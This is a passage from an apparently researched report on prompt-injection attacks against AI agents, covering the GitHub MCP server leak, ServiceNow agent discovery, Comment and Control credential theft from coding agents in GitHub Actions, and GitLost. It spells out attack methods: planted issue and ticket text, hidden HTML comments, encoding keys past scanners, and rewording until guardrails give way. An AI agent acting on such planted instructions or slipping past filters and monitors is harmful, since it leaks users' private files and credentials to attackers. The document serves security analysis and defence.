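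The five successes don't show that an attack through a document shared by a colleague would work as well. PromptArmor didn't test that route, and it would probably be harder. A skill exists to give the agent instructions, so the attacker's text was where the model should expect commands. PromptArmor had in mind a user who finds a skill online and uploads it, but staff can pass skills to one another just as easily. PromptArmor says that the attack doesn't depend on where the planted text comes from, and its *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* names untrusted content that the agent reads as the main risk.

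PromptArmor published the finding as a warning about the product's design, not as a bug for Microsoft to fix. It did report to Microsoft a separate flaw that let data leave the closed environment where Cowork runs. Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which would stop Cowork from obtaining the links. Staff could then read files on those sites only in a browser and couldn't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

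### Colleagues, outside senders and sharing settings

An outsider could carry out GeminiJack with only an employee's email address. But an email normally sits in one person's mailbox, so if the assistant respects permissions, the email can affect only that person's answers. A colleague can put a file in a folder that the whole company reads, and the assistant may then retrieve it whenever anyone asks about its subject. Noma's claim that a shared document could catch "any employee" who searched fits a file in such a folder better than a document shared with one person.

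Colleagues are also better placed than outsiders to make the assistant give false answers. The director in the ConfusedPilot example would expect sales reports from the sales staff, but a stranger's report would look odd once he saw the source. RoyChowdhury and colleagues criticised vendors for concentrating on outside attacks, and cited Microsoft's assurances that Copilot keeps company data from vendors, governments and other outsiders. Such protections do little against a false report written by an employee.

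An outsider stealing data usually needs it to leave the company, which the company may be able to prevent, for example by refusing to load images from unknown servers. A colleague may be able to collect the data inside the company, like the agency guest in the invented example. Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* describes how the firm Miggo Security sent a meeting invitation with hidden instructions, and Gemini copied the user's private data into a new calendar event while telling the user that the time slot was free. Anyone allowed to see the event's details could read the data, and in many offices colleagues can see one another's calendars.

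Whose text can reach the index depends on which sources administrators connect and on several sharing settings. These settings control whether people outside the company can share files with staff, who can add files to a shared drive, and whether a new file or link is open to the whole company or only to named people. Email and invitations are the hardest to control, because a sender needs no sharing rights to put text in someone's mailbox. A company could exclude outside mail from the assistant's sources, but the assistant would then miss most of what customers and suppliers write.

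Sentra (2026), a firm that sells tools for cleaning up file permissions, warns that Gemini can bring up any file a user can access, including forgotten ones. It lists company-wide access, risky shared drives, old links and external sharing among the problems to fix. Sentra is concerned with how much the assistant can reveal, but the same settings also affect how many people a planted file can reach. A folder that everyone can read and write gives an attacker more to steal and more people to target. Closing such folders would limit attacks like GeminiJack, but it wouldn't have stopped the saleswoman, because she shared her report with a director who had good reason to read it.

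## The GitHub MCP server, 2025: a public issue that exposed private repositories

A company can close the shared folders that let a colleague plant text, but a public GitHub project depends on strangers opening issues. Some developers now ask an agent to read those issues. In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a single issue could make such an agent publish information from its user's private projects.

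### One token for every repository

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository, but only the owner and invited people can read a private one. Invariant Labs set up an account with a public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive information about the user.

The user used Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, which connected to GitHub through the GitHub MCP server. GitHub publishes this program so that language models can work with repositories. It gives the model tools for listing issues, reading files and proposing changes, and passes each tool call to GitHub.

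GitHub also has to determine whose permissions apply to each call. *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks*, a blog post by the security vendor Formal, reproduces the settings for this. The user creates a personal access token, a string of characters that stands in for her login, and pastes it into the app's configuration. A token can cover one repository or everything its owner can open. The token in Invariant's demonstration covered everything, so the agent could open the private files even when the user had asked it only about the game.

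### From the issue to the pull request

The attacker opened an issue in the Pacman repository, praising the project and complaining that its author deserved more recognition. The attacker asked for a new chapter about the author in the game's README, the file that introduces a project to visitors. The instructions were to draw on the READMEs of all the author's repositories, list the author's other projects and not worry about privacy. All of this was in visible text.

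The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a Brown University master's thesis (Ntousakis, 2026), describes the tool calls that followed. The agent listed the issues and, in doing so, read the attacker's text. It then listed every repository the token could reach and opened the README in each, including a private one with personal details. Finally, it wrote what it found into a new version of the public README.

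The agent submitted the new version as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's owner can accept or reject. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the text never became part of the README, but everyone can see a pull request in a public repository. The pull request disclosed the name of a private project, Jupiter Star, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The attacker didn't need a link or a server of his own to collect the data, since it appeared in the repository where he had posted his issue.

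Invariant had created the repositories for the demonstration, so no real person lost anything. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) retells the episode as a real theft, in a series meant to promote Docker's own security product. Invariant published one successful session and gave no success rate. It described its planted text as relatively simplistic and said many off-the-shelf detectors missed the attack, but didn't name the detectors.

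Accounts of the user's request differ. According to Willison, asking Claude to "take a look at the issues" was enough to trigger the attack. If that was all she asked, any change to the README went beyond her request. Docker and Ntousakis report that she also told the agent to address the issues. That meant acting on what strangers wrote, and a new README section is an ordinary request. An agent that ignored every instruction in an issue couldn't do this work, so it would have had to recognise that reading the project author's other repositories wasn't a proper part of the job.

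### Toxic agent flows

Invariant calls this kind of attack a toxic agent flow, in which planted text causes an agent to make a harmful sequence of tool calls. The user had connected the server so that the agent could list issues, read files and open pull requests, and GitHub correctly allowed each action because her token permitted it. The harm came from combining these actions in one session, where the agent read a stranger's text, then read private files, and then wrote to a place the stranger could see.

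In tool poisoning, an earlier kind of attack on MCP, the tool itself is malicious, so users can reduce the risk by installing only tools from sources they trust. That wouldn't have helped here, because GitHub's server was genuine and worked as GitHub intended. akhilesharora points out in *Exfil through an approved tool* that a list of approved tools wouldn't have helped either, since the user had approved the tool that opened the pull request. akhilesharora, who develops a security tool called Herkos, concedes that Herkos wouldn't have prevented the leak and could only have left a signed record of it.

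Willison had expected problems mainly when people combined several MCP servers, such as one that reads private data and another that brings in hostile text, but this attack needed only the GitHub server.

### The dispute over the token

Invariant's post first announces a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but later says that the server's code isn't at fault. According to Invariant, the problem is architectural. It affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model or app, and GitHub can't fix it by patching the server alone. Invariant sells software that supervises agents from outside, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

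Several programmers in a long discussion on Hacker News, a technology forum, blamed the user instead. They argued that she had given the agent a token for everything, and that anyone who shares a credential should expect the recipient to be able to do whatever it permits. GitHub already offered fine-grained tokens that could be limited to a single repository. With one of those, the agent could still have obeyed the attacker's issue, but GitHub would have blocked its access to the private files.

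The critics are right about the demonstration. GitHub checks the token on every request, so the limit holds even if the attacker completely controls the model. David C recommends this kind of control, in ordinary software outside the model. Invariant agreed that an agent should reach only the repositories it needs, but argued that token permissions are often too rigid for this. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who found the attack with his colleague Marco Milanta, wrote in the discussion that people want general agents they don't have to unlock one repository at a time.

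Limiting a token to a single repository removes much of a general agent's usefulness. A developer couldn't ask which of her projects still use an outdated library, or have the agent fix a bug in a public library by studying the private application where the bug appears. She would need a separate token for each project and have to change the configuration whenever she switched. Creating the tokens is also tedious. One commenter described facing 20 or 30 separate permissions and could imagine people giving up and creating a token that never expires and gives access to everything. Another said he had done this.

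Even experienced users can miss the narrower option. One developer in the discussion found that Jules, Google's coding agent, requested full access to his GitHub account, so he created a second account for it and gave that account access to only the repositories he wanted the agent to touch. Another commenter told him that he could have limited Jules to specific repositories in GitHub's settings.

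When someone claimed that standard security practice made the problem trivial to solve, Willison asked which practice he meant. The obvious candidate is least privilege, giving a program only the rights its task requires. That works well for a program with one fixed task, but a general assistant gets a new task with every request while its token stays the same. The user must therefore choose between a token that is too broad for most requests and one that is too narrow for some. In this respect Invariant's description of the problem as architectural is fair, although the user could still have prevented this leak.

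Other commenters blamed GitHub and argued that its server should never let one session mix private and public repositories. The reply was that the server receives separate calls and can't tell whether the text of a pull request came from a private file. But the server could instead record which repositories a session reads and, once it has read a private one, refuse to write to public ones. GitHub could therefore have done more than Invariant's wording suggests, at least for agents that take all their private data from GitHub. An agent that also reads its user's email could still copy an email into a pull request, because GitHub's server would have no record of the agent reading it.

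heise blames the user's carelessness and also MCP itself, which it says neglects security, for example by placing session identifiers in web addresses and giving poor guidance on logging in. Those may be real weaknesses, but they played no part in this leak. The attacker never interfered with the connection or pretended to be someone else.

### "Always Allow"

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant says that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does, though it gives no figures. Some of the Hacker News critics discounted the attack because it seemed to require the user to switch off the protection that would have stopped it.

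A user who read every request might well have stopped the attack. She would have seen the agent ask to open private repositories while working on a public game, and later ask to publish a README containing her salary. But she would also have had to approve many harmless calls. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* calls the result confirmation fatigue, and says that an approval prompt protects the user only if she checks every detail of the action. A stranger's technical issue might also give the agent a plausible reason to look in another repository.

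GitHub has faced the same trade-off in its own products. According to its *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, always requires confirmation for calls to MCP servers, but it runs some built-in tools, such as those that read files, without confirmation because approving everything would be tedious.

One commenter suggested that the server ask for confirmation whenever the model tries to write to a public repository. Users would see fewer prompts, and the remaining ones would appear at the point where private data becomes public. The user would still have to read the whole change and could miss a leak less obvious than a salary. She could also click "Always Allow" on that prompt, if the app offered it.

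### One repository per session

Invariant's remedy keeps the broad token but limits the agent to one repository per session. Its product, Guardrails, checks the agent's tool calls against written rules. The GitHub rule compares each call that acts on a repository with the earlier ones, and raises a violation if the repository's name or owner has changed. The user can choose any repository, but has to start a new session to switch to another.

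Docker built a version of the rule into its gateway, a program that sits between the app and its MCP servers. A script records the first repository the agent touches and refuses calls to any other. In Docker's published test, the script allowed a request for a file in a public repository and then blocked one for a file in a private repository. The test output doesn't show an agent under attack.

In Invariant's demonstration, the rule would have stopped the agent when it tried to open the first private README. But as Docker acknowledges, the attacker's text would still have reached the model. The agent could then have followed it inside the Pacman repository, for example by changing code or closing genuine issues in the user's name. A token limited to that one repository would not have prevented this either.

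The rule may not cover calls that don't name a repository. The agent learned which private repositories existed by asking for a list, and a rule that compares repository names can't check such a request. Unless the rule also covers listing and searching, the agent could still publish the names of private projects, which were part of the original leak. Docker calls its policy "bulletproof", but the rule applies only to GitHub and wouldn't stop the agent from leaking private data from a connected chat service or the user's own files.

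The rule also has the same main drawback as the single-repository token. The agent can't use two projects in the same piece of work, even when the combination is harmless, as with two public repositories. But the rule protects against insiders in a way that a ban on mixing private and public data wouldn't. A contractor with access to one of a company's private repositories could plant an issue there and wait for a manager's agent to copy in material from another. The ban wouldn't apply because both repositories are private, but the rule would still block the agent from the second one.

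Ntousakis proposes a gateway called SAMOS that bases its rules on confidentiality instead of repository names. Once the agent has read a public issue, the gateway marks the session as public and blocks any later read of a private repository. The agent could still work across public projects. But GitHub's server uses the same tool to read public and private files, so the gateway can't tell from the tool's name which kind of repository a call will open. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report this or splitting it in two. Someone also has to label the tools by hand, and the labels have only two levels, so they wouldn't protect one private repository from a person invited to another. He works through Invariant's attack to support the design but doesn't measure how often the gateway blocks attacks or interrupts legitimate work.

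### GitHub's response

GitHub doesn't appear to have answered Invariant publicly. akhilesharora found no reply and no entry for the flaw in the public vulnerability database. In August 2025, a member of the public filed an issue on the server's GitHub page reproducing the attack, and it went stale without an official response. Slack and Google, by contrast, had replied directly to the researchers who reported flaws in their products.

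GitHub's post on VS Code describes a security researcher's tests of Copilot, in which the agent read an issue through the GitHub MCP server and the issue's text made it send a GitHub token from the user's computer to an outside website without asking. Tool output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GitHub and the VS Code team closed the routes the researcher had used, mostly by requiring confirmation. According to the post, VS Code can't control the underlying cause, which is that models have difficulty telling instructions from outside data. Invariant similarly holds that the weakness lies outside the server's code.

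In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and block any call that contained one. It named prompt injection as a reason and warned that the scan wouldn't stop leaks of other data. The scan probably wouldn't have blocked Invariant's demonstration, since a salary, a plan to move abroad and the name of a project don't look like credentials. GitHub also advised users to give their tokens as few rights as possible, as the critics on Hacker News had.

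Soon after Invariant's disclosure, someone proposed that the server show the agent only text from people with permission to change the repository. DevClass thought this crude because it would hide many useful contributions from outsiders. In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional filter of this kind. It also began removing hidden text by default, which wouldn't have affected Invariant's issue because its text was plainly visible. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, Noma Security, the firm that disclosed GeminiJack, reported in July 2026 that a public issue could still leak private repository contents through GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents as automated jobs.

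## ServiceNow, 2025: a support ticket acted on with an administrator's rights

Most help-desk tickets come from people who can't read one another's tickets. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, described how someone who could only file tickets could use one to read a ticket they weren't allowed to see. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the attacker's ticket, and that agent passed the attacker's instructions in the ticket to a more capable agent. AppOmni sells security software for online business applications, including a product meant to stop this kind of attack.

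### Agents that find one another

ServiceNow's software tracks requests that staff make of other departments, such as a report of a broken laptop. Each request becomes a ticket, a record with fields for its description, category and other details. Now Assist, since renamed Otto, is ServiceNow's set of AI features. Its agents can classify tasks, investigate IT problems and process emails, according to ServiceNow's *Set up Now Assist AI agents*.

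Each agent has its own tools and usually a narrow job. If an agent can't finish a task, Now Assist can find another agent to help, even if nobody has placed the two in the same workflow. Costello calls this agent discovery and describes two components that run it in the background. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When a task needs an agent, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one.

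The Orchestrator can choose only agents that are on the same team and marked "discoverable", and the underlying language model must support discovery. The default setup met all three conditions. When an administrator published an agent to a chat assistant, Now Assist marked it as discoverable and put it on the same team as the other agents there. Both language models that customers could select supported discovery.

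Costello says that customers often don't notice the grouping. An administrator might publish one agent in January that summarises tickets and another in March that edits records, and think of them as separate tools. From March on, the summarising agent could pass work to the editing agent.

### The two tickets

Costello put several agents, including two of ServiceNow's ready-made ones, into a chat channel that only the administrator could use. The categorising agent could read an incident ticket's fields and summarise the ticket. The record-management agent could read, create and update records in any table under ServiceNow's general task table, including the incident ticket table.

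He then created an account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. ServiceNow's access control lists, which determine who may open or change a record, prevented this account from opening an earlier ticket. He used the account to file a new ticket, whose description told any agent reading it that it had to copy the earlier ticket's description into the new one before it could complete its task. The instructions added that the agent could look for other agents to do this if it couldn't do so itself, and that it could then continue with its original task.

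When the administrator set the categorising agent to work on the new ticket, the agent read the attacker's instructions along with the other fields. It had no tool for editing tickets, so it passed the task to the record-management agent in the same team. That agent read the restricted ticket and copied its description into the attacker's ticket. The attacker could read the copy because he had filed that ticket.

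ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. The data reached the attacker through a field in the company's own ticket system, without a link, an image or a message to an outside server. The attacker had to give the number of the ticket he wanted. The two tickets in the demonstration had consecutive numbers, so an attacker who didn't mind which ticket he got could have tried numbers near his own.

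The administrator might have seen nothing unusual, because the planted text let the categorising go ahead after the copying. She could have noticed the new description if she had opened the ticket afterwards.

Costello published one successful run and gave no success rate. It is good evidence that the attack was possible in a real ServiceNow system, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work or whether anyone had used it against a company. The AI Agent Index lists the work as risk research, not an incident, and found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

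### How a weaker agent recruits a stronger one

Giving an agent few tools is normally a sensible precaution. The categorising agent could do little harm alone, because it could only read a ticket and describe it. Agent discovery weakened this precaution, since planted text that reached one agent on a team could lead the others to use their tools. Costello concludes that the possible damage depends on the tools of the whole team.

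The record-management agent would also have had much less reason than the categorising agent to refuse the instruction. The categorising agent found it in a ticket field, where a careful model might treat it as data. The record-management agent received it as a task through ServiceNow's own system, and presumably could not tell that it had started as a stranger's text.

An attacker doesn't always need a second agent. If the categorising agent had been able to edit tickets, it could have done the copying itself, like the single agent that leaked private repositories through GitHub's server. Discovery matters because it can expose even a company that has carefully divided tools among its agents.

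### Second-order injection and the administrator's rights

Costello calls the attack second-order prompt injection. In second-order SQL injection, an application stores the attacker's text without harm, and a later query runs it as a command. Similarly, the ticket was harmless until someone else's agent read it. The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, and the term "second-order" emphasizes the delay and the second person involved.

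According to Costello, an agent is particularly susceptible if its task involves reading a field that someone other than its user filled in. Almost every help desk ticket has such a field, because staff handle other people's requests.

Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of the person who started the interaction, even when they act on text someone else wrote. In the experiment, both agents worked with the administrator's delegated authority, so ServiceNow checked whether she could read the restricted ticket and edit the attacker's ticket, and she could do both. The attacker's own lack of access therefore didn't block the attack. Restricting the chat channel to the administrator didn't help either, because the attacker never had to talk to an agent.

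If the agents had worked with the ticket author's rights, the attack would have failed when the record-management agent tried to open the restricted ticket. But agents with only those rights would do help-desk work poorly. For example, they couldn't compare a new fault with colleagues' earlier reports, because the person reporting the fault can't read them.

In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent assign roles to a malicious user, including the administrator role. This is more serious than leaking a ticket, because an attacker with the administrator role could log in and read the records directly, without waiting for anyone's agent.

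The role test also depends more heavily on who starts the agent. A support worker's agent could leak any ticket she can read, but it couldn't grant a role she has no right to grant. Costello had an administrator do the categorising, which maximised the possible damage. On many help desks, staff with narrower rights would do this work.

On a system with outgoing mail enabled, Costello also had an agent email the contents of records. An attacker who used this route wouldn't need to be able to reopen his ticket, but the data would leave the company's system, so controls on outgoing mail might catch it.

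### ServiceNow's reply

ServiceNow's security team told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports that ServiceNow called it an intentional design choice.

Costello told The Hacker News that the software's actions were "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He found this alarming because the settings are easy to overlook.

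ServiceNow has a reasonable case, because the agents did only what the administrator could have done herself and customers controlled all the relevant settings. But she had asked for a ticket to be categorised, and her right to copy a restricted ticket doesn't mean she wanted to. Slack's first reply to PromptArmor had likewise addressed only the user's permissions. ServiceNow's customers also had less choice than the GitHub user, who had created the broad token herself, because their agents were grouped without their asking for it.

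Agent discovery was on by default, but someone may have had to allow the tools to run unsupervised for the attack to work. Costello says that these attacks succeed only when tools can run without a person's approval. In a later article on another flaw, AppOmni found that the record-management agent's tool for creating records required approval. The two-ticket attack needed tools for reading and updating records, and Costello doesn't say whether those required approval too.

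### The four recommended settings

The Hacker News summarizes AppOmni's advice as four measures, including supervised execution, where a person must approve an agent's tool call before it runs. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that can send email or create, read, update or delete records. ServiceNow lets an agent's builder choose whether a tool runs supervised when adding it.

Supervised execution could have stopped the experiment before the record-management agent read the restricted ticket or before it changed the attacker's ticket. An administrator who had only asked for a ticket to be categorised should have found it odd that the agent was about to read a different one. The change would have been easier to miss, because it affected the ticket she had asked about and she would have had to read the new text to see what was wrong. A request to make someone an administrator would have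 been much easier to notice.

AppOmni also advises customers to keep one system property switched off. When on, the property makes an agent with at least one autonomous tool run all its tools without approval, including those that an administrator had set to supervised. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* listed the property as off by default in October 2025, so most customers wouldn't have to change anything. Leaving it off wouldn't have stopped the experiment by itself, because it only keeps supervision in force where a company has chosen it.

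Putting the categorising agent and the record-management agent in separate teams would have blocked the recruitment, because the Orchestrator couldn't have found an agent to do the copying. The planted text would still have reached the model, and might have made it file the ticket under the wrong category or write a false summary. AppOmni accepts that separate teams only limit the risk to what the agents in one team can do. They also prevent agents in different teams from helping each other, which is the purpose of discovery. A team that has to both read and update tickets would remain exposed.

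The last recommendation is to monitor what agents do and compare it with what the user asked for. An agent that was asked to categorise one ticket but opened another and copied its text would stand out. Simple monitoring would have revealed the theft but not prevented it. AppOmni (2025) says that its own product, AgentGuard, launched on 19 November 2025, prevents prompt-injection attacks on Now Assist agents and quarantines malicious users.

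Investigators would have more evidence here than in the Slack case. ServiceNow records each tool an agent runs and keeps the record for 13 months, and the stolen text would be in a ticket the attacker had filed from his own account, unless he had been able to remove it.

### Changes to the defaults

ServiceNow has removed the ready-made record-management agent in response to the other flaw, not the two-ticket experiment. AppOmni reported that flaw in October 2025. It let an outsider impersonate any user and run agents as that user. ServiceNow patched it on 30 October for most customers whose systems it hosts. Costello warns that customers can still build agents that are just as powerful.

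ServiceNow also changed how agents get their rights. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes a 2025 release that required anyone building an agent to specify who could use it and whose identity it ran under. A December 2025 release added role masking as a required setting. A role in ServiceNow is a bundle of permissions, and a masked agent can use only the roles that its user holds and its builder has approved, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*. Without masking, an agent inherits all of its user's roles, according to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*.

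Role masking would probably have stopped the attacker from becoming an administrator, as long as the builder had left the administrator role off the approved list. It's a weaker defence against the copying. An agent that manages tickets needs a role that can read them, and if that role also covered the restricted ticket, the agent could still have copied it, because masking narrows the administrator's rights in a way that doesn't depend on who wrote the ticket the agent is acting on.

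The default setting that decided the experiment hasn't changed. As of September 2026, ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* says that an agent runs under the identity of the person who invokes it unless it is given a dedicated account with fixed roles, called an AI user. An AI user with very few roles would limit what planted text could make the agent do. But ServiceNow also suggests AI users for agents that need more rights than the person asking, and a low-privilege participant could use rights he lacks simply by making a request to such an agent.

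Newly activated ServiceNow systems run an agent only if an administrator has specified who may invoke it. Existing customers who upgrade have to opt in. The restriction protects against people who call an agent directly, but it would have made no difference in the experiment because the administrator invoked the agent.

ServiceNow may have made its prompt-injection protection stricter, but its documentation is inconsistent. In July 2025, *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described a feature that detected and logged attacks, with optional blocking. By March 2026, ServiceNow listed both blocking and logging as the default. But *Now Assist Guardian*, updated the same day, describes logging as the default and blocking as an option customers can add. It also warns that the detector, itself a language model, may miss some attempts.

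Costello says the protection was on but doesn't say whether it was set to block. If it was only logging, the detector may have recognised the planted text and let the agent continue. The experiment therefore shows that having the feature on didn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that the detector missed the attack.

ServiceNow doesn't appear to have stopped grouping agents automatically. In August 2026, ServiceNow's *Skill discovery AI agent* listed access by third-party agents as off by default for one ready-made agent. That setting applies to agents from other companies, but both agents in Costello's experiment were ServiceNow's own.

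## Agents that start on their own when someone opens an issue or pull request

In the ServiceNow experiment, the attacker's ticket did nothing until an administrator set an agent to work on it. Many software projects now run agents that start whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request, so an outsider decides when the agent runs and can try again a minute later with different wording. In 2026 researchers showed that such agents could publish a project's secret keys and files from its private repositories. In February of that year, someone used a stolen key to release an altered version of Cline, an AI coding tool with millions of installations. The attacker probably got in through an agent that read issues.

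### How an event starts an agent

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. A project's maintainers describe each job in a workflow file, which names the events that start it. When one of these events occurs, GitHub starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out the steps in the file. Projects have long used these jobs to test code. Maintainers can now add an agent as one of the steps to review each proposed change or to triage new issues, which means sorting and answering them.

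The workflow often copies the issue's title into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions. In the earlier cases, the attacker's text usually arrived labelled as the output of a search or another tool. The title has no such label, so the model receives the attacker's words as part of the request it is supposed to carry out.

The job also needs an API key to pay for the model and a GitHub token to read the issue and post a reply. Maintainers store these keys as "secrets" in GitHub's settings, and the workflow passes them to the runner, usually as environment variables, which programs on the machine can read. An agent that can run shell commands on that machine may be able to read them too. The job runs unattended, so nobody is there to refuse a suspicious tool call.

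By default, GitHub Actions doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks, as OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out. A fork is a contributor's own copy of a repository, which strangers use because they usually can't write to the original. But an agent can't review a stranger's code without a key for its model, which gives maintainers a reason to choose a setting that supplies the secrets anyway. The restriction also doesn't cover issues. Cline's triage job received an API key even though anyone with a GitHub account could start it.

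### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three widely used agents that run on GitHub Actions. He found the first himself and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan's post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces, calls the method Comment and Control, a play on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have broken into. In these attacks, the attacker used GitHub both to send instructions to the agent and to retrieve the stolen keys.

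| | Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Copilot Agent (GitHub) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker wrote | Title of a pull request | Title and comments of an issue | Hidden text in an issue |
| What started the agent | The new pull request | The new issue or comment | Someone assigned the issue to Copilot |
| What leaked | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Gemini API key | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens |
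| Where the attacker could read it | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | A public comment on the issue | A file in a new pull request |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

Anthropic's agent checks proposed changes for security weaknesses. Its software put the pull request's title in the prompt without cleaning it and started Claude with no limit on its tools. Guan wrote a title that appeared to close the prompt's own text and then told Claude to run commands. The output included the keys, and the workflow posted it in a comment as a "security finding". A maintainer might notice the keys there, but the same output also went into the job's log, which few people read. Guan thinks an attacker could collect the keys from the log without leaving any trace in the discussion.

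Google's agent works on issues, and its prompt included each issue's title, body and comments, so an attacker could open an issue and keep adding instructions in the comments. Guan's team posted several comments, each going further than the last, until the agent publicly posted its own API key.

When someone assigns an issue to Copilot Agent, it writes a pull request in response. The visible part of the attacker's issue looked like an ordinary debugging request. The rest was in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, so the person who assigned the issue saw nothing suspicious. Removing hidden text before the model reads an issue, as GitHub's MCP server has done by default since December 2025, would have stopped this version.

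Copilot had more protection than the other two agents. GitHub filtered sensitive variables out of the process in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for keys before submitting them, and used a firewall to block connections to unapproved sites. Guan had the agent read the credentials from other processes on the same machine, which the filter didn't cover, and encode them so that the scanner didn't recognise them. The firewall didn't stop the attack because the agent needs access to GitHub to work, and the pull request was on GitHub.

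Guan published one working example for each agent but no success rates. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. It is harder to judge how many projects were exposed, because the attack on Anthropic's agent works only on repositories that give secrets to pull requests from outsiders. Guan says such repositories exist but not how many there are.

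### What the vendors changed

Anthropic blocked the one command Guan had used to list the keys, added security advice to its documentation, and told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That position is defensible if maintainers run the reviewer only on changes from people they trust, but changes from strangers most need a security review.

Guan objects that Claude could get the same information with a different command. He wanted Anthropic to allow only the few tools a reviewer needs. He told SecurityWeek that his attack still worked in principle with new wording, though he hadn't tried a full bypass after the fix. His objection is sound even without that test, because a reviewer that can run almost any shell command can still read whatever is on the machine.

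Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. Guan objects that the agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who got past the warnings could do as much damage as before. The warnings are also just text in the same context window as the attacker's text.

GitHub at first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him. It described the exposure as a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further, but didn't name a fix.

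Anthropic had known about the problem since October 2025, when it received Guan's report, and it paid him in November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. It rated the severity at 9.4 out of 10 but didn't publish an advisory or request a CVE, a numbered public record of a known flaw that many companies' security tools check automatically. A maintainer who had already installed the reviewer would have had little chance of hearing about the problem before Guan's post.

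Two CVE records from June 2026 describe other flaws in the same companies' coding agents. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-54316, reports that Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, without asking the user. An attacker who got text into the agent's context could make it request particular files from his own repository there, then read the stolen data from Hugging Face's download counts. These requests also bypassed the list of allowed tools, the control that Guan recommends. Anthropic fixed the flaw, which has a severity of 6.0, in version 2.1.163. The second flaw, CVE-2026-12537, has a severity of 10.0. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes how a malicious settings file could run an attacker's code before the sandbox meant to contain the agent had started. The attack didn't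 depend on misleading a model, so a model that resisted planted text would not have stopped it. Google fixed the flaw in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub Action. Neither record reported any known attack at publication. One of the two people credited with the Gemini flaw works for Novee Security. Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that the company presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August.

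### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

In the Comment and Control attacks, outsiders obtained the keys that the agents needed to run. Noma Security's GitLost attack, published in July 2026, targeted private files instead. It used GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature GitHub released in February 2026. Maintainers describe a job in plain language, GitHub turns the description into an Actions workflow, and an agent running Claude or Copilot carries it out.

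Noma attacked a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. These four settings supplied all the elements of an attack, from the trigger to the return path, but each is unremarkable alone. For example, an agent that answers questions about a company's software might well need to read more than one repository.

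Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched the READMEs from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma tried variations until a small change of wording got past them.

Noma ran the test on its own repositories and linked to the issue and the job record so others could check the result. It didn't say how many attempts it needed. The private file was a README with a short project description. The workflow's settings didn't limit the agent to READMEs, but an attacker who wanted source code would have had to know or guess which files to ask for.

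The attacker Noma describes needs a GitHub account, because GitHub accepts issues only from people who are logged in, but he has no rights in the organisation he attacks. Noma calls him unauthenticated and says he needs no access or credentials, which isn't strictly accurate. A throwaway account is enough, but GitHub can still suspend it, and maintainers can check it before they let its owner's text start an agent.

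The agent started when the issue was assigned. GitHub normally lets only people with rights in a repository assign its issues, so an outsider needs a maintainer or an automated rule to do it. In Noma's test, a rule assigned the issue immediately. A maintainer assigning issues by hand would have looked at the request first, but would have seen only a plausible message from the sales department. Noma says the attack also worked with other workflow events.

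The Next Web reported that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw, and that Noma said no code change could fix it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the workflow's setup. The disagreement resembles the one over the GitHub MCP server, where critics blamed the user for giving her agent a token with access to everything.

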